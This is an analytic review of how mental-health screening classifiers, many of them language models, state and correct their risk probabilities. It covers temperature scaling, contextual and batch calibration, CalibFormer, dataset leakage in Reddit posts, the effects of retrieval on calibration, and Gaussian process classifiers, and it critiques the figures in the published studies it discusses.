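Recalibration changes whom a clinic assesses only if the clinic refers everyone above a set risk, rather than filling a fixed number of slots. It can't make the classifier better at telling ill people from healthy ones, so any fall in the true average Brier score must come from better calibration. Berta and colleagues use this fact to judge corrections.

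The ranking of people by risk is certain to stay the same only if everyone gets the same correction. Separate corrections for men and women could move a woman above a man whose stated risk was higher before correction.

Temperature scaling can also change how posts rank by risk when the model has more than two labels. Suppose the model gives post A a 50% probability of suicidal ideation and a 50% probability of depression. It gives post B 45% for suicidal ideation, with the rest split equally among three other labels. At a temperature of 0.5, A stays at 50% for suicidal ideation but B rises to 67%, so a moderator who reads the riskiest posts first would start with B instead of A.

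### Correcting a prompted classifier

A prompted language model can favour one answer because of the prompt's wording or its examples. Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, measures this bias by replacing the patient's text with a placeholder such as "N/A". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 70% for the placeholder, the method subtracts the logit of 70%, which is 0.85, from the logit for every patient. A patient's probability of 80% then becomes 63%. Batch calibration, from 2024, estimates the bias by averaging the model's probabilities over a batch of real cases. Neither method needs labelled data, apart from any worked examples already in the prompt.

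Both methods assume that an unbiased model would favour no label, which is usually wrong in screening. If 10% of a clinic's patients are depressed, a patient about whom nothing is known has a 10% risk. If the model's predicted risks were already correct and averaged 10%, batch calibration would treat that average as bias and raise a correct 30% to 79%. A clinic that knows its prevalence can avoid this by shifting the logits until the average predicted risk matches the prevalence.

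Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) note in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* that such methods aim to improve accuracy rather than calibration. They tested a related method that estimates the bias from the examples in the prompt. With Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and randomly chosen examples, it raised the average ECE from 0.257 to 0.278.

Another correction that needs no labels uses the model's own rating of how typical each case is. Qin, Liu and Nguyen (2024), in *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration*, had models rate the scenario in a medical exam question from 0 (highly atypical) to 1 (typical), then multiplied the stated confidence by e^(rating − 1). For GPT-3.5, this cut the ECE on US licensing questions from 0.35 to 0.08. But the multiplier is never above 1, so the method can only lower confidence. That would help almost any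 overconfident model and harm an underconfident one. The corrected Brier score was 0.26, no better than the 0.25 GPT-3.5 would have got by stating 50% every time.

Dhar and colleagues' own method, CalibFormer, uses the labelled examples in the prompt as a small calibration set. A language model reads the prompt in order, so researchers can record its probabilities for each example before it reaches the label. Comparing these probabilities with the labels shows how often the model was right and how confident it was. CalibFormer is a separate, very small network that takes this record and the model's probabilities for the new case, and estimates the chance that the model's label for that case is right.

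Dhar and colleagues trained it once, on three language models and ten classification tasks, and tested it on four other models and eight other tasks without further training. For comparison, they also used two methods to fit a temperature to the examples in each prompt. The table gives the average ECE with randomly chosen examples. For temperature scaling, it gives the result of the better method.

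| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (four tasks) | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |

Temperature scaling alone produced more than half of the improvement for every model. Each run used only 200 or 300 test questions, so chance probably accounts for part of the remaining error.

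CalibFormer is attractive for a clinic because it needs no labelled cases beyond the handful in the prompt, and it worked with as few as five. More flexible methods do badly with so little data. In a comparison using 5 to 15 examples, the average ECE was 0.054 for CalibFormer, 0.086 for beta calibration and 0.111 for isotonic regression.

None of the eight tasks concerned mental health; the closest was a set of medical exam questions. CalibFormer estimates how likely the top label is to be correct, then gets probabilities for all the labels by finding the temperature that gives the top label that probability. With two labels, no temperature can bring the top label below 50%. So even if CalibFormer estimates that a "not depressed" label is less than 50% likely to be correct, the patient's predicted probability of depression cannot rise above 50%.

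### Four kinds of Reddit post

Recalibration can go wrong if the calibration set overlaps with the training data. A model tends to be both confident and correct on text it has already seen, so the fitted temperature T would be too low and the model would remain overconfident about new people.

*Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of overlap in 262,276 Reddit records about anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation. The labels came from public datasets and mostly reflect the forum where a post appeared. Of the records, 149,195 were original posts and 113,081 were altered copies, made by swapping in synonyms or deleting random words to enlarge the smaller categories.

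They first split the records at random, as many studies do, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. Of the test records, 29.1% were near-duplicates of a training record. To find less obvious overlap, they matched each altered copy to the original post it most resembled. By this measure, 50.2% of the test records shared an original post with a training record. After they removed the near-duplicates, 30.0% of the remaining test records still did.

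Schizophrenia was the worst affected because its 35,000 records came from 500 original posts, so every schizophrenia record in the test set had a counterpart from the same post in the training set. Boulila and colleagues report that F1 for this category is close to 1 under a random split and 0.62 to 0.77 when records from the same post are kept in the same set. They also cite a study of mental-health posts in which a similar fix lowered the average F1 from about 0.96 to 0.67.

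For their main results, they first split the original posts into training and test sets, and allowed altered copies only in the training set. This left 22,380 test posts, of which 0.4% were near-duplicates of training posts. They couldn't check whether the same author appeared in both sets, because the merged data didn't include usernames.

The classifier averages the probabilities of three fine-tuned language models of the BERT type, which are far smaller than chatbots. Each model was overconfident, with a fitted T between 1.33 and 1.45. After correction, their average was underconfident, probably because averaging ignores agreement. When three models each give a label 80%, the average is also 80%, even though their agreement may justify a higher probability. Boulila and colleagues therefore fitted a second temperature to the average, T = 0.886, which makes the probabilities more extreme.

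| Measure | Before the second temperature | After |
|---|---|---|
| ECE of the top label | 0.0063 | 0.0033 |
| ECE averaged over the four labels | 0.0121 | 0.0106 |
| Brier score | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

An ECE of 0.0033 is very low, and probably close to the noise floor for this many posts. But it measures confidence in the top label, and 85% of the test posts were in the suicidal ideation category, which the classifier recognises easily (F1 of 0.97). The correction helped much less by the measure in the second row, which covers the probability of each label separately and so is closer to what a screening service needs. The unchanged Brier score also suggests that little was left to correct.

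The study shows less about screening than its size suggests. Every post belonged to one of the four categories, so the classifier was never tested on posts by people who were well. The classifier also relied partly on people naming their own condition. Its average F1 was 0.84 on all the test posts and 0.79 on those that didn't name a condition.

Boulila and colleagues then tried the classifier on SDCNL, a separate collection of Reddit posts about depression and suicide. They removed posts that resembled their own data and split the remaining 1,808 into two sets with no authors in common. The classifier was overconfident on these posts. A temperature of 1.50, fitted on 892 posts, halved the ECE on the other 916, from 0.066 to 0.033, which is about what sampling noise alone would produce in a sample of that size.

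The correction reversed direction on the outside posts. In a two-label model, the first temperature, 0.886, would raise a 90% probability to 92%, while the temperature fitted on the outside posts, 1.50, would lower it to 81%. Applying the first correction to the outside posts would therefore have made the overconfidence worse. All the temperatures fitted on those posts were above 1, for both single models and combinations. Yet the outside posts came from the same website and the same kinds of forum as the original ones, and a clinic's interviews would differ far more. Boulila and colleagues conclude that users can apply the same procedure to new data but should refit the temperature for each new setting.

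### A correction that changed almost nothing

*Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* reports a case where recalibration seemed to fail. The researchers recruited 79 adults with suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the past month and analysed data from 70 of them. For 28 days, an app captured each person's phone screen every five seconds while the phone was in use. Six times a day, a second app prompted them to rate two statements, "I think about taking my life" and "I want to die", from 1 to 5. Any rating above 1 counted as suicidal ideation.

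The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that accepts images as well as text, to predict each answer from the screenshots taken in the previous two hours. The model produced a probability for each screenshot, and the researchers averaged these into one risk per assessment. They trained it on the first 70% of each person's assessments and tested it on the other 1,123, of which 34% were positive.

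Much of the model's AUC of 0.83 came from differences between people in how often they had suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replaced each prediction with that person's average, the AUC rose to 0.86. Within a single person's assessments, the median AUC was 0.70, and it was no better than chance for people the model had not trained on.

The calibration slope was 4.89 and the intercept was −2.24. The researchers fitted Platt scaling on 523 of the test assessments and applied it to the other 600. The slope was still 4.74, and the Brier score fell only from 0.147 to 0.146.

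The researchers argue that averaging hundreds of screenshots pulls the estimated risk towards the middle, because most of them contain little about suicide. They think correcting this takes something more sophisticated than a simple increasing function.

This explanation doesn't account for the result. Platt scaling on logits fits the same slope and intercept that the calibration check measures. If the first slope was 4.89, the correction should have multiplied every logit by about five. Repeating the check on the same 523 assessments would then give a slope of exactly 1, even if the averaging had distorted the risks in some complicated way. On 600 similar assessments the slope should be near 1, with some random error, so a slope of 4.74 means that the correction did almost nothing.

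A different explanation, which the study doesn't discuss and which is only an inference from its numbers, is that the researchers calculated the slope from raw probabilities instead of logits. On that scale a well-calibrated model has a slope of roughly 4 to 5, for the same reason that σ(4p − 2) stays fairly close to p over most of its range. If the reported slope and intercept come from one regression, they imply very different things on the two scales:

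| Stated risk | Implied actual risk, if the slope is on logits | Implied actual risk, if it is on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | below 0.1% | 27% |
| 50% | 10% | 55% |
| 75% | 96% | 81% |

If the middle column were right, the stated risks would be badly wrong, and Platt scaling should have lowered the Brier score substantially. The score fell by only 0.001, which fits the right-hand column, where the risks need little correction. If that column is right, the slope of 4.89 would not be evidence of severe underconfidence.

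Some underconfidence may still be real, since in the study's calibration plot, suicidal ideation occurred substantially more often than the model estimated among its highest-risk predictions. The researchers advise using the model's outputs only to rank moments by risk. Recomputing the slope from the logits of the same 1,123 predictions would show whether that caution is necessary.

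## Does retrieved material in the prompt improve the probabilities?

Retrieval adds labelled cases or reference text to the prompt before the model answers, whereas recalibration adjusts a probability after the model has produced it. Retrieval often makes the answers more accurate. There is much less evidence that it improves the calibration of the probabilities, and irrelevant material can make calibration much worse.

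### From a search to a finished prompt

A developer starts by building a store. An entry can be a past transcript with its reference label, or a piece of reference text such as the description of a symptom. An embedding model converts each entry into a list of several hundred numbers. When a new transcript arrives, the same model embeds it, and the software looks for the entries with the highest cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction:

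cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and those at right angles score 0. The software pastes the K most similar entries into the prompt next to the new transcript.

In *Detecting neuropsychiatric fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease using patients' own words*, Castelli, Sousa and colleagues (2025) retrieved labelled cases. They recorded 33 people with Parkinson's disease answering the question "How do you feel right now?", once after an overnight break from their medication and once after a dose. To classify each of the 66 recordings as on or off medication, they searched the other patients' recordings for the most similar transcripts. The prompt described how patients tend to feel in each state, gave the retrieved transcripts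 as examples, and ended with the transcript to classify. Gemma 2 9B did best with six examples and Llama 3.1 8B with ten. The confidence score was the probability of the answer's first token, averaged over several wordings of the prompt.

R-GCRED, Saidi and Almulla's depression classifier, splits an interview into segments and, for each one, retrieves the five closest entries from a list of depression symptoms. Each entry has a definition, example phrases, and rules for avoiding false matches with slang or irony. GPT-4.1 then processes the segment with the five entries. For each symptom, it marks whether the segment supports it, contradicts it, or does neither, rates the intensity from 0 to 2, and quotes up to 25 words as evidence. A small neural network converts the findings from the whole interview into a risk, which temperature scaling then corrects. GPT-4.1 does not output a probability,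 so retrieval can affect the risk only through these findings.

### What similar cases can tell a model

Labelled cases can show a model how common a condition is among people like the new patient. Suppose the stored cases are representative of a clinic's patients, and three of the ten most similar to the new patient are labelled depressed. A risk of about 30% would be a reasonable first estimate, even if the model had no other information about how common depression is at that clinic. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, because it is based on only ten cases. A language model also combines the labels with its own interpretation of the transcript in some unknown way, so its probability may differ from that share.

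The retrieved cases' labels are informative about risk only if they keep their natural proportions. If a developer always retrieves five depressed and five non-depressed cases, the labels don't reflect how common depression is. Suppose 10% of the clinic's patients are depressed. A model that treated the examples as a representative sample would multiply everyone's odds of depression by nine, raising a 5% risk to 32% and a 20% risk to 69%. The developer could correct this by subtracting ln 9, about 2.2, from every logit, but only if the model had raised the odds by the full factor of nine.

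The retrieval store can cause the same problem. About 30% of the people in DAIC-WOZ screened positive, so if a clinic with 10% prevalence used those interviews as its store, everyone's predicted odds could rise almost fourfold.

Similar embeddings also don't guarantee similar risks. Two people who both talk about losing a job may have similar embeddings although only one is depressed. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) points out that similarity in wording or meaning may not reflect how useful an example is for the prediction. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that similar examples often have little influence on the model's decision.

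A model may also copy the label of the last example in the prompt, or the most frequent label. A developer can reduce the effect of order by running the same examples in several orders and averaging the probabilities. Dhar and colleagues compared CalibFormer with alternatives that included this method, using five orders. Averaging doesn't help if the examples themselves are misleading. Castelli and colleagues found that changing the examples changed both the classifications and the predicted mood scores. Similar examples gave fewer errors than random ones, and the results varied much less between runs.

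### More examples, more accuracy, uneven calibration

*A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) tested models with zero to eight labelled examples in the prompt. In most of the tests with few examples, accuracy and calibration error rose together. Adding the first example increased both the most. Temperature scaling did not directly fix the miscalibration, and calibration got significantly worse when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

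*Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) found that more examples lowered the ECE but not the macro-averaged calibration error, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero but a macro-averaged error of 50 points, because its confidence is off by 10 points on right answers and 90 points on wrong ones. The paper suggests that examples steadied the model on questions it could answer, but also raised its confidence on questions it couldn't. In screening, the model would then be more confident about patients it misjudges.

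Both studies used models that are now old, but Dhar and colleagues found in 2026 that calibration still doesn't reliably follow accuracy. Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, while the ECE changed erratically. On a task of deciding when to call a software tool, the ECE got worse even though accuracy was stable.

In their results, retrieving examples by cosine similarity instead of choosing them at random lowered Phi-4-mini's average ECE from 0.257 to 0.183. Retrieval seems to have helped, but the model was still badly calibrated. Applying CalibFormer lowered the error further, to 0.061.

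Retrieval can lower ECE without making the model better at judging its own answers. If the model is 90% confident in every answer, with or without retrieval, and retrieval raises its accuracy from 65% to 72%, the ECE falls from 0.25 to 0.18. A clinic that later used the classifier on harder cases would lose the improvement.

### Relevant and irrelevant text

Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, separated the effects of good and bad retrieval. They gave nine models 2,206 medical questions with four options each. In place of search results, they inserted either the question's own explanation or three explanations from unrelated questions. They measured confidence as the model's rescaled token probability for its chosen option.

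The table shows three of the models, with the inserted text placed before the question. The average confidence combines the published averages for right and wrong answers. The calibration error is a variant of the ECE designed to avoid bins with very few answers.

| Model | Inserted text | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | none | 60% | 63% | 0.04 |
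| Qwen2.5 72B | correct explanation | 90% | 81% | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | three irrelevant texts | 46% | 66% | 0.20 |
| Phi-3.5 | none | 52% | 57% | 0.06 |
| Phi-3.5 | correct explanation | 86% | 96% | 0.10 |
| Phi-3.5 | three irrelevant texts | 52% | 85% | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 70B | none | 38% | 40% | 0.02 |
| Llama 2 70B | correct explanation | 73% | 50% | 0.22 |
| Llama 2 70B | three irrelevant texts | 32% | 39% | 0.07 |

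The correct explanation made all three models far more accurate, but their calibration got worse. Qwen and Llama 2 became underconfident because their accuracy rose much more than their confidence. Phi-3.5 became more overconfident. The irrelevant texts worsened Phi-3.5's calibration the most, raising its confidence by 28 points while its accuracy stayed the same. With these texts, Qwen lost 15 points of accuracy and became slightly more confident.

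Ozaki and colleagues read their results more favourably, concluding that irrelevant text rarely raises confidence and that Phi and Qwen are better calibrated when given the correct explanation. Their figures support the second claim only for a smaller, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose calibration error fell from 0.12 to between 0.07 and 0.10. The paper also covers a second dataset, PubMedQA, but its confidence figures for that dataset with inserted text repeat those for the first, which looks like a copying error.

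The position of the text also mattered. When Phi-3.5 received the correct explanation and two irrelevant ones before the question, it was 85% accurate with a calibration error of 0.10. When they came after the answer options, it was 76% accurate with a calibration error of 0.16.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested the written confidence of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters as they answered general-knowledge questions using Wikipedia passages. The average ECE was above 0.4. Small models' written confidence can be this poorly calibrated without passages, so this result alone doesn't show that the passages caused the error.

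A controlled experiment by Liu and colleagues gives clearer evidence. They gave two of the models a passage with the right answer, then added two more passages. Average confidence rose when the added passages were irrelevant, or on topic but unhelpful. Added passages that supported a wrong answer harmed calibration most, increasing average ECE by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other. In that case, confidence stayed about the same even though the passages contradicted each other.

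A screening prompt would often contain conflicting evidence, since people who talk alike can have different labels. If five of the ten retrieved cases were labeled depressed and five were not, the labels would give little reason for a confident answer, but a model that behaved like those in the experiment might still give one.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found a similar pattern in general-knowledge questions. Calibration was worse when none of the retrieved passages was helpful, and models tended to be underconfident when one was, as Qwen and Llama 2 were in the medical test. It would be hard to correct both errors with a single temperature.

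Researchers have tried two remedies for bad retrieval. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 2,000 examples to judge how useful each passage was before answering, and report that ECE improved by 10.9% on familiar kinds of questions and 8.0% on others. In *When to Trust*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer from a database of linked facts, which are often overconfident when the retrieved facts are incomplete. Their method tells the model to suppose first that its evidence was poor, and then that it used the evidence badly. Each answer is scored partly by how often it comes up again.

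Irrelevant material is hard to avoid in screening because a search for the five closest entries always returns five, relevant or not. R-GCRED retrieves five symptoms even for a segment about traffic. It instructs GPT-4.1 to mark a symptom as neutral if the segment has too little information about it, which should limit the harm.

### How much of R-GCRED's improvement comes from retrieval?

Saidi and Almulla tested versions of R-GCRED with and without retrieval on the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews:

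| Version | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a plain prompt | 0.83 | 0.121 |
| R-GCRED without temperature scaling | 0.89 | 0.102 |
| R-GCRED without retrieval | 0.84 | 0.061 |
| Full R-GCRED | 0.89 | 0.038 |

The full system's ECE is about two-thirds lower than the plain prompt's, but temperature scaling accounts for most of the difference. Removing temperature scaling raises the ECE by 0.064, while removing retrieval raises it by 0.023. Retrieval seems to have helped more with ranking, since the AUC falls from 0.89 to 0.84 without it.

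The comparison with other classifiers also gives R-GCRED an advantage, because only its result is marked as calibrated. The ECE was 0.092 for a fine-tuned BERT, 0.078 for MentalRoBERTa, a language model trained on mental-health text, and 0.074 for a baseline called "Evidence + Logistic Regression". All three had a lower ECE than R-GCRED did without temperature scaling. Retrieval may have contributed to the third result, but Saidi and Almulla don't explain where that baseline's evidence came from.

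The plain prompt might have improved a lot with the same correction, because it already ranked people fairly well (AUC 0.83). Its Brier score was 0.205, hardly better than the 0.211 from giving everyone the prevalence as their risk. Saidi and Almulla don't say whether its probabilities were token probabilities or numbers the model wrote out. To isolate the effect of retrieval, they would need to compare the same system with and without the retrieved definitions, fit a separate temperature for each version, and test both on far more people.

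The sample is too small to support a difference of 0.023. In each of five rounds, the researchers trained the network on about 131 people and tested it on 37 or 38. They used another 20 people, six of them positive, both to tune the network and to fit the temperature. They report averaging each measure over the five rounds.

Judging by its F1 and sensitivity, the full system classified about 86% of people correctly. On 38 people, a perfectly calibrated model that gave every prediction 86% confidence would have an average ECE of about 0.045 with one bin and 0.10 with five. The reported ECE of 0.038 is below both. This may be due to chance or a different calculation, such as pooling all 189 predictions, but we can't conclude from it that retrieval improved calibration. Saidi and Almulla also ran R-GCRED on 909 eRisk users, which would have allowed a more informative check, but they report only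 the AUC.

A second table describes what seems to be the same system without retrieval, but gives it an AUC of 0.86 and an ECE of 0.067. The table is titled "Expected architectural ablation of retrieval grounding", and two other tables have "Expected" in their titles. The article discusses all three tables as results without explaining the word, so readers can't be sure the numbers are measurements.

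In one of those tables, 7.6% of the symptoms that GPT-4.1 marked as present or contradicted had no support in the text. A check that compared each finding with the quoted passage reduced this share to 1.9%, and the ECE fell from 0.071 to 0.038. If these are real measurements, checking the model's evidence improved calibration at least as much as retrieving the definitions did.

### Calibration in related health studies

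Castelli and colleagues also found that their best models were not well calibrated, although they classified 65 of the 66 recordings correctly. The main article doesn't describe the calibration errors, but they must be mostly underconfidence, because with 98.5% of the labels right, the average confidence can't be more than 1.5 percentage points too high. Averaging the probabilities over several wordings of the prompt may have contributed to the underconfidence, since any disagreement between them pulls the average towards 50%.

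Gemma's one mistake was to give a 73% probability of "on" to a patient who was off medication. The mistake is more understandable because this was the only patient whose mood score was better without the drug than with it. The reported accuracy is probably too high, because the researchers chose the number of examples by how well the models did on the same recordings used to measure accuracy. They also classified medication states, with exactly half the recordings in each, so the study doesn't show how adding similar cases to the prompt would affect the estimated risk of a less common condition.

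The most encouraging calibration result comes from a study that did not use retrieval. In *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health*, Li, Karampatakis and colleagues (2025) had models label the sentiment of 400 posts from two lung-health forums as positive, neutral or negative, and give a confidence score from 0 to 1. The reference label was the majority view of five experts. The study tested OpenAI's o3 with a bare prompt, with the experts' labelling rules, and with the rules plus a few examples.

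With the bare prompt, o3's confidence differed noticeably from its accuracy, especially in the middle of the range. Adding only the rules still gave uneven results. With both rules and examples, o3's confidence closely matched its accuracy on the reliability diagram, and its scores were spread between 0.5 and 1. The same material didn't help o3-mini or GPT-4.1, whose scores were bunched too closely to separate good labels from bad ones. Nearly all of o3-mini's scores were above 0.8.

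Li and colleagues suggest that o3's reasoning explains the difference, but o3-mini is a reasoning model too. They don't report an ECE, and with only 400 posts spread over several bins, chance could affect the results. If a bin holds 30 posts and the true accuracy is 60%, the observed accuracy will typically be off by about nine percentage points. Every post also got the same examples, which experts had carefully chosen. An automatic search may find worse ones.

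### Studies that measured only accuracy

Several mental-health systems search the person's own words to give the model the passages most relevant to each symptom, instead of a whole interview or years of posts. *Explainable Depression Detection in Clinical Interviews with Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, RED. It infers a short profile of the person and uses it to write a search query for each of the eight PHQ-8 symptoms. It then retrieves one passage at a time until a language model classifies the evidence as sufficient. A second search adds general knowledge about how people think and feel in social situations.

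On the development portion of DAIC-WOZ, GPT-4o had an F1 for depression of 0.74 with a direct prompt, 0.79 with ordinary retrieval and 0.88 with the full RED system. The portion has only 35 people, so the direct prompt's scores correspond to seven errors and the full system's to three or four per run. RED outputs a label without a probability, so the study provides no evidence about calibration.

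In the master's thesis *Developing AI for Mental Health*, Mashayekhi (2025) compared reference text with labelled examples on posts from X. Retrieved documents alone improved detection of suicidal posts but worsened detection of depression. Adding labelled examples to the documents improved results on every task and cut error rates by up to 5.6 percentage points. Depressive and suicidal posts remained hard to tell apart because they share much of their vocabulary. The thesis reports F1 and error rates, so it can't show whether the examples also made the models more confident in their remaining mistakes.

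Ravenda, Bahrainian and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs effective psychological assessors?*, had language models fill in the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire on the severity of depression, on behalf of Reddit users. Each question offers four answers of increasing severity. The software embeds all four and retrieves the user's posts closest to each. It uses how densely the posts lie around each answer to retrieve as many as seem to share its meaning, on average 9 to 20 per question depending on the embedding model. This should bring in fewer irrelevant posts than retrieving a fixed number would. A language model then reads the posts and picks an answer, and the sum of the answers gives the severity.

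The method matched or beat earlier systems on these data without any training. Ravenda and colleagues measured how often the models' answers and severity levels matched the users' own, and how close the models' scores came to the users' scores. They did not measure calibration. A clinic could turn the total score into a risk by fitting a logistic regression to people with known outcomes. The study's two collections together have 90 users with completed questionnaires, too few to show whether those risks were right.

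## How does a Gaussian process arrive at a probability, and when can it be trusted?

Like retrieval-augmented prompting, a Gaussian process classifier judges a new patient by comparison with labelled cases, but it combines their labels using an explicit formula. It represents each person as a list of numbers, such as a language model's embedding of a transcript, so researchers can add the classifier without changing the language model. *Precision Psychiatry Applications with Pharmacogenomics* reports that psychiatric researchers have used these classifiers with brain scans and clinical data to predict the course of depression.

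### From labelled cases to a score

Lecture slides from the University of Trieste, which draw on Rasmussen and Williams's 2006 textbook, present Gaussian process classification as an extension of logistic regression. Logistic regression computes a person's score, or logit, as a weighted sum of the input numbers, whereas a Gaussian process classifier allows the score to be any smooth function of those numbers. The sigmoid function σ then turns the score into a probability.

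The method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over score functions before anyone looks at the labels. The usual prior has an average score of zero for everyone, and a kernel sets how closely two people's scores are related. Milios, Camoriano and colleagues (2018), in *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification*, use the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

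k = a² × exp(−d² / (2l²))

Here d is the distance between the two people's lists of numbers, a² is the variance of the scores, and l is the length scale, which sets how far apart two people can be and still have similar scores. If a² is 4, about 95% of scores lie between −4 and 4 before the model is fitted to any labels, which corresponds to risks between 2% and 98%. The correlation between two people's scores is 0.61 if they are one length scale apart and 0.01 if they are three length scales apart.

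The labels then update the prior by Bayes' rule, and the result is the posterior. If a labelled person is depressed, functions that give that person a high score become more probable. Because the functions are smooth, the scores of similar people rise too. This table shows what a single depressed case does to the stated risk of a new patient, with a² = 4:

| Distance from the case, in length scales | Average score | Variance of the score | Stated risk |
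|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 2.26 | 68% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 3.36 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 3.97 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 4.00 | 50% |

Even a patient with exactly the same numbers gets a predicted risk of only 68%, because one case is weak evidence. If there were ten such cases and three were depressed, the predicted risk would be 33% and the variance would fall to 0.41.

The exact posterior has no simple formula. A "depressed" label makes very low scores improbable but hardly distinguishes a high score from a very high one, so the posterior is lopsided. Software replaces it with a bell curve (a Gaussian), commonly chosen in one of three ways. *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998) uses Laplace's approximation, which centres the curve on the most probable scores and sets its width by how sharply the posterior falls away from them. Expectation propagation goes through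 the cases repeatedly, adjusting the curve until its mean and variance fit each label's contribution. Variational methods choose the curve that maximises a lower bound on the probability of the observed labels.

The table above uses Laplace's approximation, which gives a risk of 68% in the first row. The exact risk is 70%, so the error is small in this case. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, found that expectation propagation was better than Laplace's approximation and surprisingly close to the results of long simulations.

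Exact calculations also become slow with many cases, since they take about eight times as long when the number of cases doubles. This hardly matters for 189 interviews. For larger datasets, researchers summarise the data with a few hundred "inducing points". Milios and colleagues used between 200 and 500 for datasets of up to 4 million training cases.

### Averaging over the uncertainty

The posterior gives each new patient a range of possible scores, with mean m and variance v. The stated risk is the average of σ(score) over that range, as Harvey Mudd College's *Gaussian Process Classifier* explains. A good approximation is:

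stated risk ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

A mean score of 2 gives a risk of 0.88 if the variance is zero. If the variance is 4, dividing by the square root, 1.60, lowers the score to 1.25 and the risk to 0.78. Some classifiers replace the sigmoid with the cumulative normal distribution Φ, which gives an exact formula for the average, Φ(m / √(1 + v)). *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses this version to estimate whether a machine wrote a text.

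Dividing the score by √(1 + πv/8) is temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each patient. Patients who resemble many labelled cases have a temperature close to 1, and unusual patients have a higher one. Separate temperatures can change how patients rank, which a single temperature can't do when there are two labels. For example, a patient with a mean score of 2 and a variance of 4 gets a probability of 78%, and ranks below a patient with a mean of 1.5 and no variance, who gets 82%.

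Averaging over the possible scores pulls every risk towards 50%, so it raises low risks. A mean score of −3 gives a risk of 5% with no variance and 13% with a variance of 4. At a referral threshold of 10%, a patient with the second risk would be referred for assessment only because the score is uncertain.

A clinic may also want to see the variance. One patient can get 50% because half of several hundred similar people were depressed, and another because nobody in the data was similar. More labelled cases could change the second estimate a lot but would barely move the first.

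### The risk of an unfamiliar patient

The average score returns to the prior's average far from all the labelled cases. If that average is zero, the predicted risk is 50%, however rare the condition is. A clinic where 10% of patients are depressed would therefore assign a 50% risk to anyone unlike its previous patients. At a 10% referral threshold, it would refer all of them. If it filled a fixed number of assessment slots by predicted risk, it would place these patients ahead of those with a well-supported risk of 40%.

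*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) proves that, for inputs outside the range of the training data, equal probabilities give the best worst-case result on strictly proper scoring rules such as the Brier score, where lower is better. A prediction of 50% always scores 0.25, whereas a prediction of 10% scores 0.81 if the patient is ill.

The proof assumes that nothing is known about unfamiliar inputs, but a clinic usually knows roughly how common depression is. If 10% of unfamiliar patients are depressed, stating 10% for each gives an average squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for stating 50%. The rate among these patients may differ from the clinic's overall rate, and a clinic might reasonably decide to assess all of them. It could do that openly by referring anyone whose prediction has a high variance, without telling them that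 they have a 50% risk.

The remedy is to give the prior a different average score, either by fitting it to the labels or by setting it from the known prevalence. The obvious choice for a prevalence of 10% is the logit of 10%, which is −2.20. This isn't low enough, because the averaging pulls the risk back towards 50%:

| Average score in the prior | Stated risk far from all data, if the variance is 4 |
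|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| −2.20 | 20% |
| −3.52 | 10% |

The prior's average also matters for familiar patients when there are few labels. Suppose a patient's numbers match those of ten labelled people, one of whom is depressed. A prior average of zero gives the patient a risk of about 17%, and an average of −3.52 gives 11%. If researchers fit the average to data whose prevalence differs from the clinic's, such as the 30% in DAIC-WOZ, unfamiliar patients will get roughly that prevalence as their predicted risk.

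Not every implementation returns to the prior's average far from the data. In a one-dimensional example in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, a variational Gaussian process's predictions there depended on where its inducing points were. A developer can check for this by giving the classifier irrelevant text and looking at the risk it predicts.

### What the Bayesian average guarantees

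The stated risks are calibrated on average if the prior, the kernel and the assumed link between scores and labels are all correct. Suppose we drew thousands of score functions from the prior, used each one to simulate the patients of a different clinic, and fitted a classifier to each clinic's labels. Across all the clinics, 30% of the new patients given a risk of 30% would be ill, because the stated risk is defined as the expected outcome given the labels.

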